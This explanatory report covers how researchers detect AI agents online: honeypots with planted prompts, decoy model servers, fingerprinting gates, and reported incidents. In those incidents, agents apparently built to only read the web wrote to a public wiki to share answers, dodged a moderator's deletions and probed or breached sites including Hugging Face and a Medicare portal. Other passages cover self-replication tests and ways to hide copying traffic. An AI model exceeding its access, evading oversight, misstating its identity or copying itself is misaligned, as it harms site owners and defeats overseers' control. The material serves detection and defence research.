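Honeypots attract AI agents to researchers' own machines, so researchers can look for them without searching other people's records. Honeypots also attract a great many scripts and a few human intruders. In late 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, published a way to tell the three apart.

### Planted instructions and response times

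*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoys at ten addresses in several countries that imitated badly protected servers accepting remote logins. The researchers got the decoys listed on Shodan and Censys and used domain names that suggested defence work. The login banner, files and output of common commands contained messages addressed to a language model. One message asked the visitor to run a made-up command, and another asked for the name of the first US president.

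A script normally ignores such a message, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type an answer. In laboratory tests, agents built on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone is weak evidence of an agent, since most of the scripts that attacked the decoys were just as fast.

| Visitor | Follows the planted message | Answers within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
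| AI agent | Often | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |

One visitor followed the message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although it didn't reveal its original instructions in response to a second message meant to elicit them. Another followed the message but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this visitor was probably a person who happened to comply, but a slow agent would have looked the same.

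### Fourteen detections in 16.6 million

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents. The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions through December 2025. Of these, 14 passed the planted-message test, and three of those also passed the timing test. The 14 amount to one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions, close to the one-in-a-million base rate in the hostile-sessions example.

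The 14 interactions may involve fewer than 14 separate agents, because they came from only seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses accounted for six of them. The total is also a poor measure of the number of ordinary attackers, since one address alone made 156,368 attempts.

The low count is still fairly good evidence that agents made up a tiny share of the traffic to these decoys up to the end of 2025, unless nearly all agents ignored the planted messages. Even if the messages had caught only 1% of agents, the true number of agent interactions would have been about 1,400, or one in 12,000.

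The count is much weaker evidence about the rest of the internet. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that their decoys receive only a narrow slice of attacks, and that more advanced attackers may choose better-protected targets. The method may also be getting less effective, because developers now train models to resist planted instructions, and a model that reasons at length before each step could take longer than 1.7 seconds.

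### Decoys that pose as AI services

A newer kind of decoy imitates a server that runs a language model. Many people host models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that doesn't require a password by default. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security firm SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers open to the public in 130 countries. Attackers look for these servers, and for stolen keys to commercial models, so that somebody else pays for the computing, which security firms call LLMjacking.

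Running AI agents on a stranger's Ollama server also makes them harder to detect, because a model provider never receives their requests. But if the server is a decoy, its operator sees what a model provider would have seen, including the attacker's instructions in plain text.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four such decoys for 84 days, up to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, but no single decoy recorded more than 1,423 of those addresses. About 79% of the interactions were requests for the server's list of models or its software version. Another 31,000 or so were simple sums, which the researchers interpret as checks that the service worked or attempts to identify the model.

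A few visitors tried to give tools to the supposed model, including ones for reading and writing files, which suggests they wanted to use it as an agent. Other tools fetched the weather or the time, so some visitors may only have been testing whether the model could use tools. The decoys had no model behind them and gave prepared answers, so they couldn't show what an agent would have done next. Not every visitor was an attacker, since companies such as Shodan and Censys also scan for these servers.

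### The "Skynet" instructions

In the summer of 2026, a decoy run by the security company Symantec received the complete instructions for an attack agent. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the operators mistook the decoy for a working model and expected it to follow the instructions. These told the model to find and break into new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The operators offered it about 74 tools and allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval, which they called "Skynet" mode after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

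A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a script to install mining software, apparently written for machines that handle camera video. The decoy stored both requests without running them.

Symantec therefore has good evidence of the operators' goals but much less of their results. The operators instructed the agent to look for more AI services and keys, so each break-in could have supplied AI access for the next. According to Infobae, they also instructed it to reinfect the same systems. If all of this worked, the agent could have spread much like a worm, except that the model would have stayed on the hijacked server while the operators' program sent its instructions to the next one.

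There is no public evidence that the agent spread to any machine. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, reports that the researchers have no evidence of its use in large-scale attacks. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gave no number of attackers or victims. But the TechRadar article opens by saying that the agent had installed miners, stolen passwords and recruited other AI systems, presenting what it was instructed to do as what it had done.

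Symantec's traffic figures are also inconclusive. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for exposed services or attempts to use stolen keys, and many could have come from people unconnected to this agent. Symantec published its findings on 21 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), so outsiders could not start looking for victims until weeks or months after the capture.

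Infobae reports that between March and May 2026, sensors run by the security firm Zenity recorded three other attackers using exposed models in a similar way. One sent a 140,000-character message that directed an automated attack program at a real French auction site and told the model not to name the program in any log.

The owner of a hijacked commercial account may notice the bill first. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some 2026 cases, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Someone whose own Ollama server is hijacked gets no such bill, but their machine slows down and uses more electricity.

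### Making an agent identify its model

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify both the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and carries out its commands. Identifying both would let defenders track the use of particular models and harnesses across attacks.

Pasquini and colleagues don't plant instructions. They build a decoy service that asks for information as a normal part of its work:

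1. The agent finds a service that seems to hold keys and passwords for electrical substations.
2. To connect, it has to state which model it runs on. The service rejects placeholders and the names of retired models.
3. It then has to write several short texts, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change.
4. The service hands over the supposed keys once it has accepted the last text.

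Each point where the agent has to supply something is a "gate". A gate is useful if different attackers respond to it differently. The researchers define its discriminating power as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))]

Here A and B are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(A) is the distribution of A's answers at the gate. E is the average over all such pairs. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each answer.

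Suppose a gate asks for a username. Agent A answers "admin" 80% of the time and "root" 20% of the time, while for agent B the figures are 60% and 40%. Then

TV = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|) = 0.2

If both agents are equally likely to visit, the best possible guess from one answer is right (1 + 0.2)/2 = 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A distance of 1 would make every guess right. Free text is much more revealing than a username because models differ in their wording, structure and choice of details.

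Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a gate like this, because nobody knows every text an agent might write. The researchers had AI agents design the decoys and improve them through simulated attacks. In each round, five models each attacked a decoy three times, and another AI agent tried to sort the records by attacker. Afterwards, the researchers had the attacking agents questioned about whether they had suspected a trap.

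### Ninety per cent, mostly from names

The agents were willing to name their models, but they often gave several names. They gave at least one false name in 32% of the test runs, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. The researchers therefore identify the model by the first valid name that isn't on a list of names often given falsely. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

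If there is no valid name, they examine the writing. They count sequences of two to five characters, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and average the results into a profile f. They then choose the model m whose stored profile T(m) gives the highest value of

cos(f − μ, T(m) − μ)

where μ is the average of the stored profiles. Subtracting it removes what all the models have in common. A new model can be added with a few examples of its writing.

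| What they identified | Evidence | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, out of 15 | Name only | 84–90% | 7% |
| Model, out of 15 | Writing only | 45–54% | 7% |
| Model, out of 15 | Name, or writing if there was no valid name | 91–92% | 7% |
| Harness, out of 4 | Reaction to delays and other tests | 92% | 25% |

The combined method was still 90% to 92% accurate on a harness or type of task that the researchers had left out when building the profiles. But most of this accuracy comes from agents giving their real names. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, 92% of runs did so, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. The researchers could still identify the right model from the writing alone in 77% of these runs.

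Accuracy rose to 79% when the researchers accepted the model name an agent gave only if they had a writing profile for that model. The fix worked partly because all three false names belonged to models outside the test set. It would probably do much worse if an agent falsely claimed to be a profiled model.

Another decoy, meant to identify the harness, left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the caller gave up, since harnesses have different time limits. It also tested whether the harness hid passwords from its own model and whether it ran several commands at once. The result is less certain for Claude Code, one of the four harnesses, because only one model used it, so the classifier could not have separated the harness's behaviour from the model's.

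Pasquini and colleagues also compared their method with planted instructions. The decoy service obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while planted instructions did so in none of 30. In the runs the researchers could assess, every agent recognised the instructions as an attempt to manipulate it. The agents still sent 27 messages to the address in the instructions, usually empty or with a made-up name. Planted instructions may therefore still reveal that a language model is present, which was all Palisade needed, but they also warn the agent.

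In these laboratory tests, every visitor was an AI agent instructed to attack the decoy. The tests show how well the method distinguishes agents from one another, but not how often it would mistake a person or a script for an agent. Few scripts would write a risk assessment, but a human intruder could, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Because agents are rare, even a small error rate could make most detections false. The tests also don't show whether agents on the open internet would find such a service or interact with it. They produced little data on the most capable commercial models, because most of them refused to carry out the attacks.

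A small trial on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one that the researchers attribute to DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness was in the laboratory tests, and nobody outside the attack can confirm the attribution. Developers can also build agents that recognise and avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues expect any published trap to become less effective over time, so they automated the design of new ones.

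### Servers the attackers left open

A decoy records only what an attacker sends it. The attacker's own server may hold the instructions, the model's name, the list of victims and the stolen data, and some attackers have left their servers open to anyone who finds them.

Google's threat analysts found an exposed server that ran several AI agents under the name exploit_agent, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The system could turn a newly released security update into a working attack and launch it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both steps "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims, so the evidence goes further than Symantec's. Still, a comment in one file described the system as a pilot. Other comments were in Russian, but that is only weak evidence of who ran it.

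In July, Unit 42 had identified DeepSeek as the model and Hermes Agent as the harness behind another campaign. Pasquini and colleagues note that Unit 42 didn't need any special traps because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

An October 2026 report by Fagerland describes attackers who targeted over 1,200 sites and breached more than 100. Like Malbear's report on Operation Snowball, it relied on a server that the operators had left open. An exposed server can thus reveal the number of successful break-ins, which is missing from the Symantec case.

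All of these finds depended on somebody's carelessness. Suppose researchers discover one in ten operations with open servers and none with closed ones. Five discoveries would then suggest about 50 operations with open servers, but wouldn't indicate how many had closed ones. Symantec's decoy has a similar bias, because the operators it caught sent their full instructions to a server they evidently hadn't tested well enough. Operators who first asked it a few difficult questions might have noticed that no real model was answering.

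This bias probably makes AI-run attacks look rarer and clumsier than they are. Google's analysts say current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, but the ones they have caught may not be typical. Other attacks have been discovered without an open server or a decoy, such as the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected from the attackers' use of its models. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, against financial, government, healthcare and energy organisations since at least August.

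## OpenAI's agents on public wikis, 2026: found from the traces they left

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that AI agents had turned DSEWiki, an almost unused German wiki, into a message board. They found about 18,000 posts, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEWiki, and traced the agents to OpenAI. They could do this without a decoy because the wiki had stored most of the posts and publishes its visitors' IP addresses.

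The agents were apparently working on timed research questions. OpenAI had meant them to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to exchange answers, sources and advice on getting around their restrictions.

### From the first edit to publication

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives most of these dates:

- **11 May:** Agents make test edits on another wiki.
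- **24 May:** They make their first successful edit to DSEWiki and start posting lists of links.
- **2 June:** A moderator notices the posts and deletes them as spam.
- **16 June:** Activity jumps, and agents make about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order. Agents begin making backup pages with names that start with ZZZ.
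- **21 June:** Visitors from OpenAI's own network open the wiki for the first time.
- **22 June:** The agents stop editing.
- **1–2 July:** They make a last, brief burst of edits.
- **4 September:** The researchers publish their findings, 103 days after the first edit.

The moderator noticed the posts within nine days, long before any researcher did. DSEWiki had received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so even a few dozen would have stood out, and about 1,900 a day followed in mid-June. But unexpected links on an old wiki are usually spam, and the moderator had no particular reason to suspect anything else.

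Nobody outside OpenAI recognised the posts as the work of AI agents until late August. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and this led the four researchers to wonder whether other agents were active on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, and its answer included old wikis.

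Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits, and many later articles repeat that figure. The researchers counted about 17,000 on DSEWiki and 18,000 in total, including other sites. Some posts are missing from these counts because DSEWiki doesn't permanently store very short edits and a few deleted pages are unrecoverable.

### Whose agents they were

The researchers had four main pieces of evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

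| Evidence | What it shows | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | What the agents called themselves | Weak, because anyone can type any name |
| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses | The agents ran on Microsoft's cloud | Weak alone, because Azure has many customers besides OpenAI |
| Addresses on OpenAI's published list for its page-fetching tool read pages minutes after agents wrote them | OpenAI's software was reading the message board | Strong, but an outside customer could also have been using the software |
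| 13 visitors used addresses registered to OpenAI | People on OpenAI's network looked at the wiki | Strong on what staff saw, indirect on who ran the agents |

About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. This suggests that the agents were OpenAI's, but language models often misidentify themselves, as the decoy tests showed.

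The fetching tool's requests are better evidence. Whoever requests a web page needs the reply, so the address in the log normally belongs to the machine that made or relayed the request. In June alone, the wiki's log recorded 380,901 requests from addresses on OpenAI's list.

The researchers had to rely more on judgement to argue that OpenAI itself ran the agents, and not one of its customers. The agents used over 3,700 different names across about six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider. They also tried things that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked for a customer. A wealthy customer with unusual permissions could still have done all this, but OpenAI confirmed its role, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

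### When the company knew

The log also suggests that OpenAI found out around 21 June, when the 13 visitors from its registered addresses first appeared. They browsed the way people do. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to employees because they behaved similarly, but this is less certain. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days and stopped the day after the first visit. OpenAI had probably shut them down, though this can't be confirmed from the log.

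So someone at OpenAI had apparently seen the pages 75 days before the public heard about them. Reuters' unnamed sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Both accounts could be true, since an engineer could have looked into the problem in June before senior officials heard of it. The sources also said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

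This evidence existed only because an old wiki makes its visitor log public and OpenAI's staff browsed the wiki from the office. Most websites keep such logs private, and a VPN would have hidden the connection to OpenAI.

### The search for other sites

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of these finds were a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers hadn't traced most of the sites to any company.

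Reuters then reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups, in an article that The Standard carried. They had used several methods:

- Some searched for strings of data from DSEWiki that had appeared on other sites around the same time. A long identical string is excellent evidence of a connection, much like the mark in Mirai's probes.
- Some matched usernames, which works well if the names are strange enough.
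- Some looked for visitors interested in the same obscure questions, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa. A student might ask the same thing, so this is weak evidence unless something else supports it.

All the investigators Reuters spoke to put the number of additional sites above ten. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, counted 18, and Von Arx's group had 23 finds it considered credible. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, so the safest figure is "more than ten". Von Arx said "We have no idea how much is out there," and the true number could be well above 23.

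The site owners learned little from OpenAI until journalists became involved. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters presented the company with these findings.

### Government websites and the Medicare portal

Some of the agents left traces on urlquery.net, a free service that opens suspicious web addresses and publishes a report on each one. On 23 September, the research group Transluce used these reports to show that agents had probed three public data providers for weaknesses while looking up ordinary information. Transluce found no successful break-ins, but the public records were incomplete, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026).

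Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, then spent 48 hours studying public records of activity between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company, in an initial post, counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had obtained data, most of it public. The company's full account, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), describes searches for exposed configuration files, an attempted attack on a US Department of Education database, and access to test versions of several sites. The company could confirm only the attempt on the database, and it believes the data from one Australian test site was already public.

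The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* states that the agents had tried to erase their traces, but it also says Asymmetric couldn't determine whether they had done so deliberately. The agents had opened private accounts with a scanning service and created temporary mailboxes, one of which deleted itself after 48 hours. Temporary mailboxes help criminals hide, but they are also an easy way to register for a website. Because records were missing, Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

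In a more serious case in Australia, an agent gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's models opened both public and non-public files on Australian health service websites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI first wrote to a public email address on 10 September, and that the message took another five days to reach the government's cybersecurity department. The government learned of the intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded better. FIRST's directory of response teams exists partly to prevent warnings from being misdirected in this way.

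### The agents on Tencent Cloud

The Swarmchasers also used urlquery.net, where they found a different group of agents that had begun work on 28 September. These agents were trying to get figures from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, on which entrances visitors used at Chinese parks, museums, zoos and hospitals. The volunteers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still active, and a full one ten days later.

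Early articles give lower numbers because they rely on the preliminary report, which counted 2,048 scans up to 4 October, when activity peaked at 1,810 scans in a day. The full report counted 2,818 attempts by 8 October, most of which failed or returned nothing useful, according to *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* in The Indian Express.

The agents' programs sent their results to online inboxes, and the inbox service shows which address created each one. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the first 16 readable inboxes came from Tencent Cloud, run by Alibaba's rival Tencent. The other seemed to belong to a person in Iraq. The full report traces all 17 inboxes that the volunteers inspected to Tencent Cloud.

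One request arrived a second after an agent created the inbox and 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere public, so it must have come from the system that created the inbox. It came through a relay named "hysandbox-ats", and Tencent uses the letters HY for its Hunyuan models. This made Tencent the most likely operator but didn't prove it, because anyone can rent a server from Tencent Cloud and whoever runs a relay chooses its name.

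The model behind the agents was harder to identify. The agents had labelled 211 scans "claude", the name of Anthropic's family of models, but their code looked more like Hunyuan's or that of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that when the volunteers asked Tencent's Hy3 model what it was, the answer was "Claude" in 29 of 36 attempts.

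When one agent used the word "fleet", the volunteers' own term for the group, the volunteers concluded that the agents had found their report. They added text, hidden from human readers, inviting agents to send questions to an inbox. Messages began arriving on 7 October. One agent said it was Claude running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The volunteers doubted this and suspected that the agents had been instructed to use that name, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. The invitation contained false claims about the help on offer, as TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* points out, and it may have changed the agents' later behavior.

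Tencent replied on 16 October that the agents had been part of its tests of other companies' models, not Hunyuan, and that some had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended. It said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination, and it promised tighter network controls. Tencent's account would fit the volunteers' analysis of the code if one of the tested models was GLM.

Tencent's acknowledgement came 18 days after the agents' first scan, whereas the DSEWiki posts took more than three months to become public. By October the volunteers knew which records to search. They were also lucky that the agents used a public scanning service, because if the agents had contacted only Amap, the main record of their visits would have been Alibaba's. Alibaba declined to comment.

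### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had far better records than any of these outsiders, but it was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity on the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents in an evaluation, which were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

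The main part of the attack began 11 days later, on 8 July, and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal tool raised an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

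Hugging Face could see the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it, and OpenAI, which had the evidence to identify the attacker, didn't make the connection until a week after the attack's peak. Investigators from METR (2026) and Redwood Research later examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

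The June alert was a real warning, but staff who run evaluations probably see a lot of strange traffic that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That suggests OpenAI had weaker safeguards on its internal research than on its customers' use.

OpenAI reacted faster in September, when another agent in training got onto the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. A person confirmed the alert within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown for the training run failed, and the agent continued for more than two hours. By the middle of the month, OpenAI had identified about 24 cases of unintended behaviour by its agents and expected to spend months searching its logs for more, according to ynet's *OpenAI איבדה שליטה על סוכני ה-AI שלה*. The company already had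 much of the evidence but had not looked for it.

### Rogue agents, or agents doing what training rewarded?

OpenAI describes the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that its models behaved in ways it hadn't intended. It said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI responds after its AI agents went rogue*, that the AI industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it doesn't look like a security incident, and promised to propose one within weeks. The Next Web agrees there was a gap. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and agents filling up a wiki don't clearly count as either, though OpenAI didn't need a standard to email the wiki's host.

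OpenAI also disputes that the agents hacked the wiki, though Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called their activity a hacking attempt. The company says the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, and Von Arx and her colleagues also think different groups of agents were involved.

Some people object to calling the agents "rogue". Leitner said that the AI was only doing what people had created it to do and that those people were responsible. The task's design supports his view. The agents had as little as about a minute to answer some questions, and other agents had already answered identical ones, so sharing answers would probably improve their scores. Willison guessed that training may even have taught later agents to look on this particular wiki, and he asked OpenAI to confirm it. Training is also a possible explanation for the Hugging Face attack. According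 to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Larsen, one of the researchers who found the posts, told Axios that the behaviour was "very obviously against lab intentions". He and Leitner could both be right, because a company can forbid something and still reward it by accident. The posts alone can't show whether the agents understood that they were breaking a rule. The records of their reasoning might, but OpenAI has those, and the researchers could read only the wiki posts.

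## Could network telemetry detect a spreading AI agent or a hidden AI-run attack?

An AI agent might spread by copying itself, or just its instructions, to new machines. A state or company might also use AI agents to attack others and hide its role. A spreading agent has to keep breaking into machines, which gives observers many chances to notice it. The operator of a hidden attack, however, can choose a few targets and stop when somebody becomes suspicious. Network records could reveal either kind of break-in, but they would rarely show that an AI system was responsible. If a company is running the model, it is much better placed to know that.

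### How well agents can copy themselves

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole process in May 2026. They work at Palisade Research, which also built the decoys with planted instructions. Their agents had to:

1. find a flaw in a website on another machine and use it to get a login;
2. take full control of that machine;
3. copy over the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, along with the harness;
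4. start the new copy and check that it answered.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), completed all four steps in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 completed them in 81%, and Opus 4, released nine months earlier, in 6%. The Claude agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

In a separate trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes and without human help, the agent copied itself to the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to India.

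The machines were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no further defences and a powerful graphics processor (GPU), and the researchers had given each machine the address of the next. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can copy itself to a suitable machine once it has found one, but not that it could find enough of them to keep spreading.

Two earlier tests gave agents access to the machines from the start. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models attempted copying tasks of varying difficulty and succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task combinations. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined whether agents would copy themselves when given a different task, such as keeping a service running. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models in that study tried to.

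### The warning of an AI botnet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He was extrapolating from the attack on Hugging Face to a more capable swarm that behaved about as badly.

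*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected replies from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought that taking over the entire internet was nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel argued that a swarm could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Both could be right, since an attack could do that much damage without reaching most of the internet.

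Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. A commercial provider can monitor and cut off its model, and an attacker with an open model still has to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An agent that hijacks GPUs avoids paying for them, but it still has to find them.

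John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that such models could copy themselves, and that the smartest ones need "massive data centers just to run them". Air and colleagues had published such evidence for a small model four months earlier. Thickstun also exaggerates the hardware needed for a single copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 13 80-gigabyte GPUs, or about two large servers. But such machines are far scarcer than the cameras and TV boxes that Mirai and Kimwolf infected, and many belong to cloud companies that can monitor their use.

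### The size of the copy

An agent that carries its model has to move a very large file. If the model has P parameters stored at b bytes each, and the connection carries R bits a second, the transfer takes

t = 8Pb / R

Copying a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each means sending 8 × 10^12 bits, which takes 8,000 seconds at one gigabit a second. An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere only has to copy its program and instructions, which might come to 10 megabytes.

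| What the agent copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 20 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and instructions only | 10 megabytes | Under 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
| 122 billion parameters, one byte each | 122 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 14 hours |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |

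The large transfers would show up in flow records even if an operator sampled only one packet in a thousand. A terabyte fills about 667 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so the sample would contain about 667,000. But companies also move terabytes for backups, video and legitimate AI work, so an operator would need another reason to suspect a particular transfer.

The agent could also make the copying less conspicuous. Copying a terabyte over 30 days takes only about 3 megabits a second, roughly as much as one video stream, but the agent would then spread slowly. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. Hugging Face would have a record of such a download, but it would look like any other customer's.

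Remote calls are much smaller. If each call transfers 200 kilobytes in total, an agent making 1,000 calls a day uses 200 megabytes a day. At that rate, it would take almost 14 years to reach a terabyte. The calls go to addresses that many ordinary programs also contact.

An agent could combine the two arrangements by installing the model on one hijacked server and having small copies of the agent call it from other machines. The copies would spread quickly, but all of them would depend on that server, much as older botnets depended on a command server. Defenders who found the model's server could cut off every copy, unless the agent had prepared a replacement.

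### Who could see each stage

A spreading agent leaves different records as it finds a target, breaks in, copies itself and keeps running.

| Stage | Who could record it | When they would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Universities with telescopes; honeypot operators; search services such as Censys and Shodan | The agent uses a prepared list |
| Entry | The target's owner, in server logs; honeypot operators | The agent uses a valid stolen password and the login looks normal |
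| Copying | Cloud companies and internet providers, in flow records | The copy is small, or travels over a network they don't monitor |
| Model calls | The model provider, including the content; network operators, without it | The model runs on the same machine |
| Coordination | The owner of the website or server the copies use; passive DNS companies, if they look up a new domain | Messages blend into a busy service |
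| Payment for computing | Cloud companies and banks; anyone, for payments on a public blockchain | The agent hijacks machines or accounts, though their owners may notice |

Entry may offer the most chances for detection because agents often fail. Suppose defenders detect and stop each attempt with probability d, and an attempt that they miss succeeds with probability s. The chance that a persistent agent gets in before anyone stops it is

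P = (1 − d)s / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − s)]

With s at one third, close to Qwen3.6-27B's rate, the agent gets into a machine 75% of the time if d is 10% and 44% of the time if d is 30%. The same increase in d cuts its chance of completing three such steps in a row from 42% to 8%. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite research with a similar conclusion, that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chances.

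However, the calculation covers only one copy of the agent. Once an agent has spread, stopping one copy doesn't stop the others unless defenders can use it to find them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect finding them to be harder than with ordinary worms, because a worm behaves the same way on every machine, while each copy of an agent can choose a different method and write new code.

How easily outsiders can detect coordination among agents depends on where the agents communicate. The agents on DSEWiki were easy to study because the wiki published its records, but if agents used a private server, its owner would have to look for their messages and decide to report them.

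Payment records could be more useful than network data if an agent rents its own computers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technology risks, told Gulf News that whoever was paying might not know the agent was there. The cloud company would have records of the account, the payment method and the times of use, but an AI start-up's records could look very similar.

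### What encrypted model traffic reveals

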